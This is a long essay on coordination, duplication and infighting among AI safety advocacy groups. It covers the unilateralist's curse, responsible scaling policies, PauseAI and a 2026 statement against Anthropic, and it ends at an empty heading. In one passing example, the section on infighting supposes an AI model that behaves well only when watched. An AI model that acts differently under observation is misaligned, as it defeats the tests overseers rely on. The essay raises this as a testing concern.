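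Each project has to work out for itself how to explain the danger to strangers. In *rcc's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, rcc (2026) objected that MIRI's film never defines superintelligence or explains how it could lead to extinction. Another user thought the film was fine because plenty of people already distrust AI companies. Neither cited a test on viewers. The three projects could share the cost of such tests. But nobody knows yet which message works, and running three campaigns is also a way to find out if somebody compares the results.

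Some duplication wastes little effort. Demand Progress' *Tech Workers, Teachers, Artists Oppose AI Preemption Measure* (2025) announced a letter in which more than 140 organisations asked House leaders to reject a ten-year ban on enforcing state and local AI laws. Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology, led a separate coalition against the same proposal, together with the youth group Encode. A second letter takes a little staff time, and a member of Congress who ignores tech workers may listen to children's charities.

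### Conflicting requests to one lawmaker

In June 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte presented the Great American AI Act, a draft bill of nearly 300 pages. According to Leicht, it would have turned the most ambitious state rules on frontier AI into federal law, made them easier to enforce and given more money to the federal centre that tests AI models. In exchange, it would have preempted many state laws on AI development.

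Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group connected to the Public First network, responded with advertisements against Trahan that attacked preemption, linked it to murders and school shootings, and left out the safety provisions. Check My Ads published a joint letter to the Senate majority leader in which more than 130 organisations opposed the bill. The signatories called the ban on state laws the heart of the proposal and the rest "wrapping". Leicht thought the other provisions contained real gains in safety.

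Leicht worries about the effect on politicians who care about frontier AI but disagree with the movement's allies on issues such as copyright or privacy. They may conclude that safety advocates will criticize any new proposal they make and run an advertisement about it. He names no one who has backed away for this reason, and he thinks the bill would probably have failed anyway. He also doesn't name a safety group that was lobbying for the draft, so Trahan may have heard strong opposition rather than conflicting messages. Better coordination wouldn't have removed the disagreement about preemption, but it could have ensured that groups on both sides told her the same thing about the provisions they liked.

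Employees of AI companies also get conflicting requests. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) wants people who are building dangerous AI to stop and to urge others to stop. The blogger Scott Alexander opposes a strategy centred on this request.

### Proposals that nobody carries forward

Green-Lowe counted more than three researchers for every advocate in US AI governance. In 2025 he wrote that this imbalance had left eleven policies "orphaned", meaning that researchers had proposed them but nobody was taking them to the people with power to adopt them. One was a windfall clause, under which AI companies would promise in advance to share most of the profits from transformative AI with the rest of humanity. The research institute GovAI had proposed the clause in 2020 and suggested profit brackets, but Green-Lowe knew of nobody who had drafted the wording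 for a company's charter or asked a company to add it.

Another neglected project was a waiver that would let AI companies discuss minimum safety standards without fear of prosecution under competition law. Nobody had drafted the letter for an official to sign. Green-Lowe reported that companies weren't very afraid of prosecution, but that the possibility gave executives a convenient excuse to stay out of safety agreements. A signed waiver would remove that excuse.

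He thought researchers should write such documents themselves, partly because drafting exposes problems that are easy to miss in a general paper. When his own group wrote a model bill, officials kept asking which department would run the proposed office. The group learned that NIST, the US standards agency, doesn't regulate and had no interest in enforcing AI safety rules. The group concluded that the Commerce Department would need a new office.

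A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that a healthy field should propose far more policies than it drafts, because some ideas turn out to be useless or harmful and people should discard many at each stage. That is reasonable if someone examines each idea before dropping it, but Green-Lowe complained that some ideas had never reached anyone whose job was to approve or reject them. He based his list of these ideas on his own knowledge of the field and invited corrections. When a reader asked about transparency rules, he said they were less neglected and pointed to three bills already in Congress.

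A commenter from CeSIA, the French group, called the movement "highly uncoordinated", with everyone pushing their own idea, and suggested that this might be harmful. Green-Lowe replied that he had tried to build coordination among US advocates and that it had helped somewhat. But he said that organisations have different funders, principles and interests, so knowing what the others are doing won't make them all switch to the same task. His answer helps to explain why orphans remain even after someone publishes a list of them. Even if every group agrees that a waiver letter would be useful, each may have promised its donors something else.

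### The unilateralist's curse

PauseAI had no part in the April 2026 firebomb attack on Sam Altman's home but had to condemn it. According to Transformer, the man accused of the attack had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server.

Well-meaning groups can also harm one another through ordinary errors of judgement, and the risk grows with the number of groups. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, examine situations where several people can each take an action alone. All of them want what is best for everyone, but each judges the action's value with some random error. If *p* is the chance that one of them mistakes a harmful action for a good one, and *N* is the number of people, the chance that at least one acts is:

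P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Suppose ten AI safety groups are each considering an attack ad against an undecided senator, and the ad would turn the senator against all of them. Each group has an independent 10 percent chance of mistakenly deciding to run it. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9 to the tenth power, or 34.9 percent. The chance that at least one runs the ad is therefore 65.1 percent, compared with 10 percent if only one group were deciding.

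No group in this example is selfish or unusually optimistic, but the group with the most favourable estimate decides for everyone. The more groups there are, the further that estimate tends to lie above the truth. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the same problem arises in reverse when any one group can block an action. If a statement needs all ten groups' signatures, and each group has a 10 percent chance of wrongly rejecting a good one, the chance that a good statement fails is also 65.1 percent.

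| Rule for the ten groups | Chance that a harmful action goes ahead | Chance that a good action fails |
|---|---|---|
| Any one group may act | 65.1% | Almost zero |
| At least six must agree | 0.015% | 0.16% |
| All ten must agree | Almost zero | 65.1% |

Voting does so well here because the groups make mistakes independently. If they always made mistakes together, each rule would fail 10 percent of the time. A vote among ten groups with the same background and funder therefore gives much less protection than the table suggests.

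Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in such situations should be less willing to act alone. They can discuss the decision, hold a vote or defer to an existing institution. If they can't communicate, each can require a larger expected benefit before acting. In one version of the model, where actions are as likely to be good as bad and errors are as large as the typical differences between actions, each of two people should act only if they estimate the benefit at more than 0.54 standard deviations. With four people, the threshold rises to 1.

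The model fits advocacy best when one group can complete an action alone, the damage is hard to undo and much of it falls on others. For example, revealing a private conversation with an official could make that official stop trusting all advisers. The model fits a call for a mass march less well, because thousands of people have to agree to take part before the call has much effect. The model also assumes everyone has the same aims. If one group wants to shut down frontier AI and another wants Anthropic to lead it safely, a vote between them would mainly show which aim has more supporters.

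The principle favours doing nothing if it is applied too widely. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a LessWrong post, argues that people already face strong pressure to conform, including loyalty to friends, loss of funding and punishment. Bostrom and colleagues also raise the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most other people with access to the papers would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than the failures, and that a vote which included outsiders might have supported Ellsberg. But they accept that acting alone may have done more good than harm historically.

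If the AI safety movement had voted on whether to appeal to the public in 2020, when most members still thought this would backfire, the vote would probably have stopped any group from trying. MIRI's leaders have since changed their minds. They could be wrong now, but if the movement had followed such a vote, it would have had less evidence about whether public appeals backfire.

### Leicht's case against a mass movement

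Leicht thinks large-scale public campaigning is a mistake that would affect everyone even if only a few groups made it. He argued in September 2025 that funders and organisations should not try to build a popular AI safety movement. Two weeks later, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers.

Leicht expects the public to associate respectable experts with fringe protesters. Few people know the arguments for AI safety, so a protest may be the first thing they hear about it. Opponents can then blame each blunder on every group in the field, especially when the protesters and the experts share funders. Leicht accepts that radical groups can help moderate ones, but only if people can easily tell them apart, which he thinks is very unlikely here.

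The book's reception gives this worry limited support. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res [Soares] and Sabien, 2026), an anniversary post named after the book, reports that the book became an instant bestseller. Its admirers ranged from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to the right-wing populist Steve Bannon, and a congressman held it up in the chamber. Yudkowsky and his co-authors have good reason to list the praise and leave out the people the book put off. Still, its blunt message about extinction did not drive all politicians and well-known scientists away from the subject.

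Leicht also fears that organised support will look manufactured. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove the proposed ban on state AI laws, and he thinks the opposition to the ban worked because politicians believed it was genuine. In his account, politicians care less about the votes of 5,000 activists than about the wider public mood those activists suggest. If the calls to Congress had come from groups that safety donors had set up for the purpose, supporters of the ban could have dismissed them, and might then have dismissed spontaneous complaints too.

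Journalists have begun to report the kind of organising that Leicht had in mind. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a crowded San Francisco Bay Area event about how to talk to ordinary people about AI catastrophe. One speaker was Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer who founded a research nonprofit and later decided the field had enough research on AI escaping human control but too few communicators. The event was not secret, but critics could easily portray it as a training camp for swaying public opinion.

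Narrow groups can attract suspicion, as mass movements do. Leicht recommends narrow groups that speak for a particular constituency, and his model is Encode, which combined youth advocacy with laws against child sexual abuse material. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* treated Encode as suspect. It reported that Encode and another group, SAIP, registered lobbyists in the same Republican states, supported similar bills and apparently used the same law firm. In Utah, a legislator introduced one of the bills days after Encode gave his campaign $10,000. So even a narrow group can look like part of a hidden operation, particularly if it coordinates well.

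What counts as manufacturing public opinion is also unclear. Wiblin points out that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but don't yet treat it as one of their most important concerns. If organisers help these people write to a politician, the letters express an opinion they already held, but may lead the politician to overestimate how strongly they hold it.

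Leicht's last main worry is that crude demands could take over the movement. The arguments about losing control of AI are complicated, so he expects a mass movement to recruit people through fears with deeper political roots, such as those about jobs, the environment or big technology companies. Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone can see whether deaths are falling. Nobody can see whether the risk of extinction from AI has fallen, so politicians could satisfy the general wish for regulation with laws that do little about frontier AI.

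In the comments on Leicht's essay, John Sherman, a video producer who campaigns on AI risk, responded with moral outrage, saying that a small group in San Francisco had no right to decide who may discuss a threat to his children. He added that successful mass movements need simple messages and that people trust their neighbours more than experts. Leicht replied that he objected only to strategists building and incubating public involvement, not to people joining in. He argued that nobody needs to build a movement if the public is as ready as Sherman believes.

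Another commenter questioned Leicht's claim that movements can't change their demands. After Britain left the European Union, the commenter said, much the same coalition came back under the same leader, complaining that elites had thwarted Brexit, and a movement for a pause could likewise keep enlarging its goals. The commenter thought this strengthened Leicht's wider case, since such a movement seldom produces good policy. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First raised a more practical objection, telling Transformer that Congress will legislate on AI anyway and that the organised groups that show up will shape the result.

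Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, considers the risk of involving the public small, though she thinks some people picture the public as a "wild and crazy god" that could do almost anything once awake. She also argues that regulating AI too much would do very little harm compared with regulating it too little, and that badly designed rules would often slow AI down by accident. If she is right, crude demands taking over advocacy would matter less, because a clumsy law may still delay AI. Her argument applies less to demands that would not affect frontier AI, such as moving a data centre to another town.

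Firebell would limit message drift by asking every member to endorse one simple statement. Leicht would probably find the statement too vague, since it describes a danger and an emergency without specifying which law would help.

### John Sherman at the Center for AI Safety

John Sherman's brief job at the Center for AI Safety in 2025 was a small test of these arguments. *John Sherman Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement* announced that the Peabody Award-winning journalist would help turn AI risk into a "kitchen-table conversation" across the United States. Transformer reports that the organisation parted ways with him a little over two weeks later. Podcast clips had surfaced in which he described going to AI companies' labs to "burn them down" as the right response to their race. The Center for AI Safety said the connotation of such statements didn't reflect its values. Sherman regretted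 the wording and said he had meant that people who learn that AI companies are risking their lives would reasonably want to shut the technology down.

Some supporters of AI safety thought the organisation had given in to its critics. dirk wrote in *dirk's quick takes* on the Effective Altruism Forum that the dismissal made the critics appear to have a valid point. Others saw an obligation to colleagues. One commenter could see how a remark like Sherman's might make everyone else's job at an advocacy group harder, and suggested that people say such things "in a different org". Another warned that a speaker with a large audience also reaches people who are emotionally unwell.

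The episode fits Leicht's worry about association. Opponents found damaging material in a hired spokesperson's old recordings, without needing a mass movement to supply it. The episode also partly fits the unilateralist's curse, since one man's choice of words created problems for people who had no say in it. But there is no public evidence that the Center for AI Safety lost access or donations because of the clips, or that it kept them by acting quickly. Sherman went on campaigning through his own organisations, where any embarrassment falls mainly on him. This separation let the movement keep both a cautious research nonprofit and an intense popular campaigner, but it protects the nonprofit only if outsiders notice it.

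### Ways to coordinate, and their price

Sharing information is the easiest remedy. A shared list of who is drafting which bill would prevent accidental duplication, and a phone call might reveal that another group is about to attack a friendly legislator. Sharing takes time and carries some risk that plans leak. Green-Lowe's experience suggests that groups will not change their plans after reading the list, and Bostrom and colleagues note that disagreements often survive full discussion.

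Joint letters constrain the groups that sign them, because it is awkward for a group to accept a compromise later that its co-signers hate. In November 2025, more than 250 organisations opposed a ban on state AI laws in a defence spending bill, according to Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025). In the Tech Oversight Project's *COALITION LETTER* (2026), 14 organisations working on child safety, disability rights, technology and AI safety asked Democrats to disavow an endorsement from Leading the Future. Both letters oppose something, which makes them easier to write, since people can reject a bill for different reasons but have to agree on its text to propose one.

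A common minimum demand avoids some of these costs, because groups agree on one point and stay free to disagree about the rest. Demand Progress (2025) and its co-signers took this approach in their May letter, where they admitted that they would "undoubtedly disagree with each other" about other provisions. The CeSIA commenter suggested that the AI safety movement demand red lines, which are agreed limits on what AI systems may do or how much risk they may pose. Even rival states have an interest in preventing the worst outcomes, many research institutes already support the idea, and most AI companies have made similar voluntary commitments. The commenter admitted that most existing red lines were too vague to implement. Vagueness is part of their appeal, so a coalition that set exact thresholds would probably lose some signatories. If it also required unanimity, any member could block a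 good text.

Groups can instead agree to specialise. The Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* quotes a letter, organised by Humans First, that asked for safeguards in the language of "America First". McCoy, who runs the same organisation's work with the left, talks about unaccountable billionaires. Each message can reach people who would ignore the other. But a journalist may put the two side by side and accuse the group of saying whatever suits its audience. Specialisation can also leave a subject neglected when one group claims it but does little with it, and everyone else stays away out of courtesy.

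Funders can change the incentives that Green-Lowe described. A donor could pay one group to draft the competition waiver and decline to fund a fourth, similar public awareness campaign. US tax law limits how much lobbying a charitable donation can support, so some neglected tasks would need other funding. The larger drawback is that when one funder chooses every group's task, its mistakes affect every group. Its funding can also be traced, and Leicht reports that senior US officials watch where AI safety money goes and readily dismiss advice they can connect to the major funders.

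The loosest arrangement is deliberate independence with mutual support, in which groups choose their own strategies, share drafts and contacts, and consult each other only before actions that are hard to reverse and could hurt the other groups. A commenter on the LessWrong post about the unilateralist's curse put a similar idea as "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." This arrangement keeps the variety of judgement that makes a vote or a portfolio useful, and groups can do most everyday work without consulting anyone. But it can't stop a group that is certain it is right. Consultation also makes people answerable for what they learn. For example, a lobbying group that knew about a blockade in advance and kept quiet can't tell an angry official that it had nothing to do with the blockade.

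## Infighting, its causes and its costs

Infighting is public conflict between groups that share a broad aim, which in the AI safety movement is to avoid a catastrophe from advanced AI. It includes a quarrel between PauseAI and a safety researcher who opposes a pause, but not one between PauseAI and a super PAC that wants less regulation.

Criticism between allies can be useful. If a campaigner points out that a researcher's test would miss a model that behaves well only when watched, the researcher can improve the test. But accusing the researcher of designing a weak test to please an AI company gives them nothing to improve, and they will probably hit back. Much public criticism combines a technical objection with an accusation about motives.

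Other conflicts come from real differences in goals. Someone who wants a careful company to build superintelligence soon and someone who wants nobody ever to build it may both say they work on AI safety, but they can't both get what they want. Anthropic is the hardest case to classify because its founders reportedly left OpenAI over worries about safety, but it now builds the kind of system that many people in the movement want stopped. People who count its staff as allies see attacks on it as infighting, while others see them as an ordinary campaign against an industry.

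### Why allies fight

| Cause | Example | What might settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Whether Anthropic's founding sped up the race | Evidence, though it may come too late |
| Tactics | Whether asking for a pause costs advocates their access | Trying both and comparing the results |
| Competition | Two campaign groups that need the same donors and volunteers | More funders, or groups with clearly different jobs |
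| Loyalty | Whether to criticise a company where one's friends work | Critics with no ties to the company |
| Suspicion of motives | Whether a company's warnings about AI are advertising | Actions that cost the company something |

Disputes about facts can be bitter when nobody can check the answer. Some critics argue that by starting a safety-minded company and then competing to build the best models, Anthropic's founders brought dangerous AI so much closer that nothing they did later could make up for it. These critics would be wrong if OpenAI and Google would have moved just as fast had Anthropic not been founded in 2021, but nobody can check whether that is true.

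Competition gives groups a reason to exaggerate their differences. A small group that wants recruits has to explain why they should join it rather than a similar group, and the easiest explanation is that the other group is timid or reckless. Insiders, by contrast, may out of loyalty hear an attack on a company as an attack on people they know and trust.

Suspicion of motives is the hardest cause to remove, because a guilty person would deny the accusation too. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, summarises a critic's case against Anthropic, including the charge that it hid clauses in severance agreements that stopped former staff from criticising it. The critic also called a co-founder's public account of those clauses a lie. After an accusation like that, an argument about testing methods becomes an argument about whether anyone should believe the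 company's test results. Outsiders have similar doubts. When AI executives warned in September 2026 that their own systems could endanger humanity, ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) raised the question of what they had to gain.

### Voluntary safety policies, from 2023

In September 2023 Anthropic published a responsible scaling policy, a document in which a company names dangerous abilities its models might develop and promises not to go further unless certain safeguards are ready. Advocates soon disagreed about whether the policy was progress or a way to make racing ahead look responsible.

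Evan Hubinger of Anthropic defended such policies that October as a better way to pause. He argued that a company would more easily accept a promise to stop under stated conditions than a demand to stop now, and that the promise would also specify what would allow work to resume. Governments could later turn the conditions into law. Paul Christiano, who then ran the nonprofit ARC, thought that a well-enforced global pause would reduce risk much more than the policies would, but that they were still worth having while no such pause was available.

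Critics of responsible scaling policies objected that each company wrote its own promises, judged whether it had kept them and could change them at any time. They also disliked the phrase "responsible scaling", which implies that companies will keep building larger models and that doing so can be responsible. They feared most that politicians would accept the policies as a substitute for regulation. ControlAI made these arguments in its campaign against the policies.

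A staff member at Open Philanthropy, writing in a personal capacity, agreed with ControlAI that the policies were insufficient but thought it a mistake to call them counterproductive "safety-washing". A company has less reason to publish a policy if it expects the same abuse either way. The critics could answer that a weak policy does harm if a government decides not to legislate because of it. The two sides could therefore agree about a policy's contents and still disagree about its value, because they made different predictions about how politicians would respond.

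In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even if its competitors didn't. The argument for the change was that a company that held back alone could fall behind without reducing the overall risk much. The Center for AI Safety's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* described a vicious cycle in which weaker commitments make companies build faster, and the faster race gives every company a reason to weaken its commitments again. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, objected instead that the policy had always paid too much attention to distant catastrophes and too little to present harms, and said that Anthropic was now dropping a "veneer of safety" (quoted in AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*).

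The change confirms the critics' prediction that a company could rewrite its own promise when keeping it became a burden. It doesn't show that the policy had no effect in the two and a half years before the change, or that Anthropic would have accepted a binding rule in 2023 if nobody had praised the voluntary one.

### Why many people who fear AI do not endorse PauseAI

In a 2025 online discussion, a student argued that everyone who thinks slowing AI down is a good idea should publicly support PauseAI, and that if a pause is much more popular than PauseAI, someone should fix that. The student asked why neither was happening.

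Some answers concerned PauseAI's proposals. Its website suggested requiring government approval to train any model above a certain size, and gave a billion parameters as an example. Hobbyists can train models of that size. The website also proposed banning the training of models expected to score above 86 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, unless developers could guarantee safety. Many models had already exceeded that score without doing harm. A supporter replied that the page was probably out of date and that the intention was to keep existing AI and regulate anything stronger. Other respondents thought PauseAI exaggerated some risks or listed every possible complaint about AI, and they didn't want to vouch for claims they doubted.

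Other people feared that endorsing a pause would hurt advocates politically. If an advocate who wants a modest reporting rule has also endorsed a pause, an opponent can tell a senator that the advocate wants to destroy America's main technological advantage. An advocate who asks only for transparency is much harder to attack. One reply was that advocates could call a pause the best solution while admitting that it isn't politically possible yet, and that this would do them little harm. Dismissing a pause even in theory, as some advocates did, makes every smaller restriction look more extreme.

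Participants also disagreed about whether a pause would help. Some would welcome a coordinated slowdown later but thought it would be dangerous for the more careful companies, or the United States, to stop alone. A ban on private development might also leave the most advanced work to secret military programmes. Another participant welcomed that prospect, because small teams that can't publish or share results would make much slower progress than today's industry.

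One participant tried to quantify the argument with a quick model. As another commenter summarized it, racing raises the chance that the United States gets to advanced AI first from 70 to 75 percent but cuts the chance of solving alignment from 50 to 25 percent. If a good future requires both, racing lowers its probability from 35 percent to about 19 percent. The commenter objected that the model compares racing with not racing, whereas a country that stopped indefinitely and alone would have much less than a 70 percent chance of being first. The first participant replied that all models are too simple and that he knew of no more detailed one.

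Some of the reasons had little to do with policy. A PauseAI supporter admitted feeling silly about supporting it, because standing outside with a placard lacks the prestige that writing a long report has in this community. Another participant disliked being unfairly accused of conspiring with AI companies, and thought a different organisation with similar goals might excite him more.

One person doubted that any such organisation could be popular, because it has to choose specific demands and a style, and each choice puts off some people who like the general idea. A sympathiser suggested having ten or more groups that push for a pause with somewhat different goals. More people could then find a group they could endorse, but this would divide a small pool of donors even further.

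Declining to endorse a group is very different from attacking it, and someone could hold most of these reasons and still want PauseAI to exist. But silence hurts a group that depends on showing politicians how many people agree with it. A researcher who supports a treaty but rejects PauseAI's thresholds could say so in one sentence.

### Tegmark's two camps

Max Tegmark, a physicist who chairs the Future of Life Institute, argued in October 2025 that the AI safety community had increasingly split into two camps. Camp A wants to race to superintelligence safely. Its members think someone will build it anyway, so their own company or country should build it first. Camp B doesn't want anyone to race, typically because superintelligence could be uncontrollable, support a surveillance state, or leave humans powerless or extinct.

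Critics accepted that Tegmark had found a real difference but worried that naming two sides would deepen the division, because people who are asked which side they are on may start to defend it. The division also groups people who never want superintelligence with people who want to wait until it is safe. Tegmark's defenders replied that both groups would recommend a moratorium now and could argue later about lifting it. One critic wasn't convinced, and described people who would most like to wait for safety but would rather make a risky attempt than never build superintelligence. They might support a temporary ban but oppose one that would be very hard to lift.

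A stronger objection is that some people fit neither camp. A safety researcher can believe that avoiding superintelligence would greatly reduce the danger, that a pause by one company would increase it, and that persuading companies to adopt cheap safeguards is the most useful work in the meantime. Someone who works at Anthropic might vote for a worldwide treaty. Tegmark's question makes such people choose whether to be classified by their hopes or by their job.

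The best argument for the division is that the phrase "AI safety" hid a conflict. One supporter called the community a "conflationary alliance", meaning people with opposed plans stay together because they use the same words for them. A donor or new recruit who wants to stop superintelligence might end up helping a company build it. The same supporter said that advocates sometimes have to fight hard and even shame people, and that the discussion habits that help a forum find the truth may not keep everyone alive. Many of the critics would reject that, because if the movement is wrong about which plan is safest, it will need those habits to find out.

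### The MisAnthropic Statement

The largest public quarrel so far began on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares started trading, with a three-sentence text called *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories say Anthropic is trying to be the first company with AI that improves itself, although it has warned that people might lose control of such systems or that a few might use them to gain too much power. They accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and the public while quietly weakening its promises and lobbying for rules that serve its own interests. They conclude that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company" and call on people to reject what they see as its reckless pursuit of power for a supposed greater good.

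An introduction above the text explains why it targets only Anthropic. Rivals are in the same race, but the organisers think only Anthropic presents itself as an AI safety company and uses that image for commercial and political gain. The timing also mattered, because the share sale raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*).

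The Center for AI Safety organised the statement, although its announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), says it "joined a rare coalition" in signing. Six days later, the Center's newsletter said it had led the effort, and the contact addresses on the statement's website are its own. In 2023, the Center had persuaded the head of Anthropic to sign its one-sentence warning about extinction.

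About 430 people had signed by the evening of 19 November, according to *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026), and more than 1,000 by 24 November. Early signatories include Tegmark, Nate Soares of MIRI, and the heads of ControlAI and both PauseAI organisations. Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie signed as executive director of CeSIA, which spends most of its time advising officials privately. John Sherman, whom the Center for AI Safety had dropped as a spokesman the year before, also signed.

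Many other signatories disagree with all of these people about AI. Guillaume Verdon founded a movement for building AI as fast as possible. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models. Rumman Chowdhury works on AI ethics, and Émile Torres is a fierce critic of the philosophies behind much of the AI safety movement. Nobel laureates in economics and physics also signed, as did three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, told Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, that the coalition's members "disagree on almost everything" but all see the danger of a company that thinks its own dominance is good for the world.

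The statement's phrase "self-serving regulation" fits two nearly opposite complaints about Anthropic. In its announcement, the Center for AI Safety accuses Anthropic of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. People who want open and fast development often accuse it of wanting strict rules because they would burden its competitors. A politician who took the statement seriously would learn that many eminent people distrust Anthropic, but not whether they want stronger or weaker laws. Some signatories also have commercial interests in the matter. Igor Babuschkin, for example, co-founded xAI, one of Anthropic's rivals.

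Soares gave a fuller argument the next day in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, posted under his forum name (So8res, 2026). He said he was unsure whether it is moral to build something that threatens everyone because you think you can do it more safely than others. But he was sure that anyone who takes on that responsibility must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it. He complained that when a television interviewer asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether AI could kill everyone, Amodei changed the subject and later said the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high".

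Anthropic's leaders have long answered this kind of criticism by saying that they can't stop the race but can run it more safely than their competitors. From that point of view, the statement punishes the company that made safety promises and spares those that made fewer, so an executive elsewhere might conclude that it is less risky to promise nothing.

Three weeks earlier, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had taken a middle position in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He praised Anthropic for some costly stands and for a safety culture he considered relatively strong but still inadequate. He thought a company could be the best available option and still not be good enough. In his view, opinions of Anthropic depend mostly on how hard people think the safety problem is. Anthropic looks good if careful engineering by people who care will solve it, but if the problem is much harder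 than that, the outlook is grim whichever company is ahead. On this view, much of the quarrel comes from a factual disagreement that neither side can settle yet, and arguing about character is a poor way to settle it.

### Private agreement and public silence

Hendrycks has said that some groups agreed in private but feared for their relationships and funding. He didn't name the groups, so nobody else can check this with them. He also has an interest in people believing that his side has more support than it appears to.

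But the incentives he describes are real. Dustin Moskovitz, whose money supports Coefficient Giving, was one of Anthropic's first investors. Anthropic has funded the Public First network, and its employees are likely to become major donors. A director who has to meet next year's payroll might well decline to sign a statement even if no one has made a threat.

But Moskovitz has criticised the pace of development himself. A New York Times article quoted in Jacobine's *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (2026) reports that he has repeatedly worried in public that Anthropic, and AI generally, is advancing too quickly for society to control. He said he had invested in Anthropic to promote safety. A grantee who repeated his worries would hardly shock him, although calling Anthropic reckless and power-seeking goes much further.

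Groups with possible reasons for caution have also criticised the industry together. In September 2026, the Center for AI Safety's political arm, the Future of Life Institute and Encode signed a letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The signatories argued that AI companies had repeatedly broken the public's trust and shouldn't write their own safety rules. They asked for binding federal standards and compulsory independent audits, with states free to go further. ARI is connected to the network that received Anthropic's money, but it still demanded binding rules. However, the letter names no company. Hendrycks's claim would predict that caution, but groups that thought the attack on Anthropic was unfair would also have avoided naming companies.

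### Research on whether infighting hurts

In *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), the American sociologist William Gamson examined 53 groups that had challenged powerful interests in the United States between 1800 and 1945. One of his measures of success was whether a group won new advantages for the people it claimed to represent. Of the 23 groups that had factional splits, 22 percent won new advantages, compared with 70 percent of the 30 groups that didn't split.

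The gap is too large to be plausibly due to chance, but splits may not have caused it. Losing can lead to splits, because members blame each other for defeats, compete for shrinking funds and try desperate tactics that their colleagues hate. Groups with very ambitious goals may also be more likely both to fail and to split. Gamson found that groups trying to displace their opponents rarely won.

An example with invented numbers shows how much of the gap the strength of a group's position could explain. Suppose that half of all groups are in a weak position, with a 10 percent chance of winning and an 80 percent chance of splitting. The other half are in a strong position, with an 85 percent chance of winning and a 15 percent chance of splitting. Suppose also that splitting has no effect on whether a group wins. Then about 22 percent of the groups that split would win, compared with about 71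 percent of those that stayed together, which is almost exactly what Gamson found. But the weak and strong groups have to be extremely different to produce this result. With more moderate differences, some of the gap would remain unexplained, so it is reasonable to think that splits did some harm.

Gamson was also studying splits inside organisations, where a group loses the money and labour of the members who leave. PauseAI and Redwood Research don't lose members when they criticise each other, so any damage would have to come in other ways. For instance, newcomers might find the quarrels unpleasant and stay away, or an official might use them as an excuse to wait until the experts agree.

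Robert Benford's 1993 study of the American nuclear disarmament movement is closer to the AI case because it also covers disputes between organisations. Benford distinguished arguments about what the problem was, what to do about it, and how to present the cause to appeal to the public. Campaigners agreed that nuclear war would be a disaster, but moderates and radicals disagreed about whether the weapons themselves or the wider political system was to blame, so a treaty could satisfy only the groups that blamed the weapons.

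All of these arguments have counterparts in AI safety. Advocates disagree about whether the danger lies in the technology or in the companies racing to build it, whether to ask for a pause or for tests, and whether to mention extinction to voters. Benford concluded that such disputes can use up a movement's energy and drive people away, but can also strengthen commitment within each faction and lead groups to divide the work between them. His evidence came from observing one movement, so it is better for showing how disputes develop than for measuring their total effect. In the British gay rights campaign, OutRage! and Stonewall were often hostile to each other and opinion still moved their way, so a movement can win without internal peace.

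### The case for open conflict

A movement whose members never criticise each other in public will keep its weak ideas for longer. In 2023, critics of voluntary safety policies insisted that companies could withdraw them, although it would have been more comfortable to welcome the policies without complaint. As a result, lawmakers had at least heard the argument for binding rules well before Anthropic changed its policy.

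Publicity can also change what an ally does when private requests have failed. Private criticism depends on the recipient's goodwill, and large companies have many other requests to consider. According to the critic summarised in *What could be more topical on the EAF*, Anthropic gave up its restrictive severance terms only after a public outcry over similar terms at OpenAI. If that is right, criticism of one company improved the behaviour of another.

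Open conflict may also persuade outsiders that the movement isn't a front for industry, especially when the target is a leading AI company about to hold the largest share sale in history. The evidence that outsiders notice is mixed so far. The headline of *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes an "acrimonious split" between the company and the movement that helped create it. But two days after the statement appeared, Shultz (2026) complained in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* that the sale had made many effective altruists at Anthropic very rich. A critic like that sees the company's success as a success for effective altruism, whatever other people worried about AI have said about it.

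These benefits depend on what the critics write. Almost any attack on a company, even a crude one, shows outsiders that the movement is independent, but an ally can correct a mistake only if someone identifies it.

### Rules for criticising allies

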